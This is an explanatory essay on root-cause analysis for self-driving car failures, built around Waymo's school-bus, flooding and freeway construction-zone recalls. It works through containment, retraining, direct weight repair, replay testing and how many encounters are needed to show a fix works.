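Drivers in Texas and many other places must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came out of a side street in Atlanta towards a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

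NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency says that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The features already existed, but Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

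On this account, the car had recognised the bus and was yielding to it, so more training images of school buses would not have helped. Waymo instead changed the logic so that staying still for a bus with flashing lights or an extended arm takes priority over getting out of the way. It decided on this change on 30 October and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

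The fix suits the stated cause well and should work even if the predictions are still wrong, because a car that wrongly calculates that it is blocking the bus will now wait anyway. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the new rule can only help if the software has detected that the bus's signals are active.

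On 12 January 2026, in Austin, a driverless Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

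A change in the car's priorities could not prevent this, because the car was acting on a person's wrong answer. A remedy would have to either change the procedure, for example by having a second agent confirm every "No", or make the car wait while its own cameras detect an extended arm. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account in March 2026, and it did not explain why the software needed a person's answer.

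In a letter sent on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed past one.

### Was there more than one cause from the start?

Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos. He writes that in many of them the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. If so, those cars did not yield to a bus and then change course, so something else must explain why they passed it.

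Koopman is a severe critic of Waymo, and he is judging from videos without the software's logs, so he can't know what the cars detected. He suggests that Waymo's move towards end-to-end learning may be responsible, but admits this is speculation. Still, a car that never slows is hard to reconcile with the account in the recall report.

Waymo's later work also suggests a second cause. The company said it had met the Austin school district about collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Such data would help software recognise active signals, which is a different problem from deciding whether to wait for them.

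The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January and complained that they were continuing after both the update and the recall, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA found most of the school bus incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete. The agency will try to determine what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

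A query is not a finding that the fix failed. The public also can't see how many incidents NHTSA counted because the agency marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

The fix may have helped even if most incidents came after it, because the period after it was much longer. There were about nine school weeks between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and perhaps 35 in the following year. If the weekly number of incidents had fallen by 70 per cent and stayed there, slightly more than half of all incidents would still have come after the fix.

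Waymo's reply makes the November update look less effective. If there were no incidents after the beginning of March, all the later incidents happened in about 13 school weeks. For them to outnumber those of the first nine weeks, the weekly number must have fallen by less than a third. Fleet growth or closer attention from school districts could explain part of this, but an update that had removed the main cause should have reduced incidents more.

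The same reply is fairly good news about the present, if it is accurate. Waymo's 12 known citations in the autumn of 2025 came within about seven weeks. At that rate, there would have been more than 30 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks since March, so having none would be strong evidence of improvement. It would be weaker evidence that the cars no longer pass school buses, because an incident can happen without a citation. The first event Waymo identified, on 22 September, led to none, and an incident in a city without cameras on its buses may not lead to one either.

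Both statements can therefore be true. The November fix may have left one or more causes in place, and later changes may have dealt with them. Waymo diagnosed a cause before it chose its first remedy, so this case is a warning about stopping at one cause.

### Cars that detected the water

The 2026 flood recall is a simpler example of a failure that looks like a perception failure but may not be one. On 20 April, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going.

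By Waymo's account, its robotaxi detected the flood it drove into but responded wrongly. Someone who knew only that the car had driven into the water might have guessed that the network had not recognised it, and collected thousands of pictures of flooded streets. Perception may also have contributed, however. A camera can detect the surface of water without showing how deep it is, so the car may have had to act on an uncertain estimate of the depth. The team could improve that estimate or add a rule to stop whenever the depth is uncertain. The rule should be quicker to introduce, but it would also stop cars at harmless puddles.

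Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles before it had a final remedy. NHTSA's 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the remedy as still under development and requires Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

### Containment can't wait for a diagnosis

Waymo was right to act before it could fully explain the flood incident. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. The recall report calls this an "interim remedy", but it is containment because it reduces exposure without fixing the cause.

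The best objection to a strict rule of "cause first" is that diagnosis takes weeks, and the cars keep meeting floods and school buses in the meantime. Containment requires much less knowledge. A team that knows roughly when and where a failure happens can keep the cars away from those places at those times, whatever the cause.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, when pupils use the buses. This would have prevented the failures during those hours, whether they came from the predictions, unrecognised lights or a remote agent's wrong answer. Waymo declined, according to Koopman, who argues that the company should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it had a proven fix.

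Waymo argued in its defence that its cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Human drivers also pass school buses, and Koopman quotes a district police official who counted more than 7,000 violations. Koopman replies that 24 violations among about 200 Waymo cars is 12 per cent of the fleet, compared with about 1 per cent of local drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi drives for most of the day and meets far more buses than a private car. Violations per encounter would be a more useful measure, and NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met a stopped school bus. Without that figure, and with more than one possible cause, pausing the service for a few hours a day looks like the safer choice.

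If a failure begins with a software release, returning to the previous release can also contain it. Engineers only need to know that the new release caused the failure, not how. But the older release brings back every weakness the new one had corrected.

Containment may also be too narrow. The April restrictions targeted faster roads. But in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

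### When is it safe to lift the restrictions?

Starting containment takes little knowledge of the cause, but ending it takes a lot. Waymo's trouble with construction zones on freeways illustrates the difference.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed".

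Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The report attributes the failures to prioritizing avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The software was meant to correct both problems and to slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Correcting both was sensible if Waymo could not tell which had caused the failures, and the lower speed should reduce the harm from either.

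In November, the failures recurred when three Waymo cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to CBS News, the department noted that the new incidents had followed corrective actions, and it will keep the ban until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and filed a new recall for closed lanes, with the remedy still in development. Either the June software had not fully corrected the causes Waymo knew about, or there was another cause. The published accounts are too brief to determine which.

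A ban also prevents Waymo from collecting the evidence needed to lift it, because cars that stay off freeways can't record freeway construction zones. Waymo planned to continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the cars could keep recording with a person ready to take over.

### Can a team just retrain and see?

Engineers often improve a network without finding out why it failed. In the tests of HUDD and SAFE, for example, most of the improvement came from having more images. If the network is weak in many conditions and new images are cheap, it is reasonable to try broad retraining.

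Whether it saves time depends on how confident the team already is. Imagine a failure with one unknown cause and three candidates, each with its own remedy. Diagnosis takes two weeks, and applying and testing a remedy takes six. Diagnosing first therefore takes eight weeks in all. If the candidates have probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, trying the remedies in that order takes on average

6 × (1 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.15) = 9.3 weeks

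If the probabilities are 90, 7 and 3 per cent, the average drops to 6.8 weeks, and it is faster to try the most likely remedy immediately, without a diagnosis. Experienced engineers who skip the diagnosis may be making this calculation informally, and sometimes they will be right. But the calculation holds only if they can tell after six weeks whether the remedy worked, which is hard when failures are rare. It also covers only time, and leaves out people's continued exposure to the failure during every unsuccessful attempt.

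Broad retraining is a slow way to fill a narrow gap in the training data. The low-sun network was trained on 100,000 images, of which 200 showed backlit pedestrians. If new images come from ordinary driving in the same proportions, doubling those 200 would take another 100,000 images. A team that knows the network needs more backlit pedestrians can send a crew out in the evening to record 200 examples.

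And no amount of retraining would have changed the remote agent's answer in Austin.

### Changing the weights directly

Direct weight repair skips most of the retraining. A program changes a few of the network's weights so that the failing images get the right output, while a set of other images, the protected set, keep theirs. In symbols, it looks for the smallest change Δ to the weights θ such that

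f_(θ+Δ)(x) = y for each failing image x with ground truth y, and

f_(θ+Δ)(x′) = f_θ(x′) for each image x′ in the protected set.

For a large network this is a hard problem, but it becomes simple if the program changes only the last layer. There, the logit for "pedestrian" is a weighted sum w · h, where h is the list of values from the layer before. The smallest change that raises this logit by an amount r is

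Δ = r · h / |h|²

The woman in the grey coat had a logit of 2 for pedestrian and 4 for background. With r = 2.5, her pedestrian logit becomes 4.5 and the network detects her. But the repair also affects every other image. For an image with inner values h′, the pedestrian logit rises by

r · (h · h′) / |h|²

Suppose a lamp post in the glare has inner values of the same length as hers, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Its pedestrian logit rises by 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0. If that logit was 2.5 before, it is now 4.5, which exceeds the background logit of 4, so the car will brake for the lamp post. The program can avoid this by adding the lamp post to the protected set, but only if an engineer has thought of this case.

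A repair in the last layer also can't separate images that reach it with the same values. If the earlier layers produce the same values for a backlit coat and plain glare, raising the score for one raises it equally for the other. To separate them, the program would have to change earlier layers, where the effects of a change are harder to predict.

Some repair methods, unlike retraining, can guarantee the right output for a range of inputs, such as every brightness level between two versions of an image. But nobody can define "pedestrians in low sun" as a range of pixel values, so such guarantees cover only a small part of what engineers want to fix.

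Finding the weights to change isn't the same as finding the root cause, because training produced those weights from the data it had. If the team repairs the weights but not the training set, the next full retraining is likely to bring the weakness back. Weight repair therefore makes most sense as a temporary correction for a narrow, well-understood failure while the data team works on the training images.

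### Replaying the failure

The obvious way to check any remedy is to replay the recordings of the original failures. The team has to run the old software on them first, because if it doesn't reproduce the failure, a correct result from the new software doesn't show that the remedy worked.

The team should also keep some failures out of the retraining. If all 60 low-sun recordings go into the training set, the new network may learn those 60 scenes without learning much about low sun in general. If the team trains on 40 and holds back 20, success on the 20 is much better evidence that the network can handle low sun. The 20 may still resemble the other 40 if they come from the same few crossings, so the team should hold back all the recordings from some locations instead of choosing recordings at random.

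Replay works less well for testing decisions than detections, because the recording contains only what the sensors registered along the path the car took. If the new software brakes or waits where the car originally didn't, the recorded images no longer match what the car would encounter, and the team needs a simulator or a test track to continue the scene. For the Austin incident, a replay could show whether the new software still requested help, but not what a different agent would have answered.

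### Looking for new failures

A remedy can also break something that used to work. Suppose a team runs the old and new networks on 100,000 labelled scenes. The old network fails on 2,000 of them and the new one on 1,820, so accuracy has risen from 98.0 to 98.2 per cent. A scene-by-scene comparison may show that the new network corrected 300 failures and introduced 120. If 70 of the 120 involve cyclists at night, the team has made the cars more dangerous for those cyclists while making them safer for other people.

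The release test therefore needs separate results for each important condition, including conditions unrelated to the remedy. It should also run the whole pipeline, because a retrained detector may find more people but place their boxes less steadily from one image to the next, and a tracker tuned to the old detector may then drop those people.

Waymo's features for making way had caused no known trouble near school buses until the August 2025 release, when a change in another part of the software altered their input. A standing set of simulated school-bus stops, in which the car must wait until the arm retracts, might have exposed the problem before the release. Waymo reports that it validated the November fix successfully but gives no details of the tests.

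### How many encounters are enough?

After the release, the team has to find out whether the failures have really become rarer. If each encounter fails independently with probability p, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, the team needs enough encounters to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

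A fleet needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters fail (the rule of three). If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,740 encounters, and if two occur, about 6,300.

A few days without citations are therefore poor evidence that a fix works. Waymo installed its November fix over 12 days. At that autumn's average rate of about 12 citations in seven weeks, the fleet would likely have received only about three in those 12 days even if the fix had done nothing. With half the fleet updated on average, the updated cars would have had about a one in four chance of receiving none, so citations alone could not have shown during the rollout whether the software worked.

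The rule also holds only if the software stays the same throughout the test, someone notices every failure, and the encounters are typical of those in service. A fleet of 200 cars that each meet one stopped school bus per school day would collect 3,000 encounters in 15 school days. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean one illegal pass every five school days on average, so the operator would probably want a stricter limit and a longer test.

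The encounters also have to be ones in which the failure could occur. If the cars fail only when a bus has an unusual pattern of lights, and one bus in 50 has it, the 3,000 encounters will include about 60 of these buses. Even with no failures among those 60, the failure rate for that pattern could be almost 5 per cent. Collecting 3,000 encounters with that pattern at the same pace would take 750 school days, or about four years. A team that has identified the pattern as the cause can borrow a bus with those lights and stage the encounter as often as it likes.
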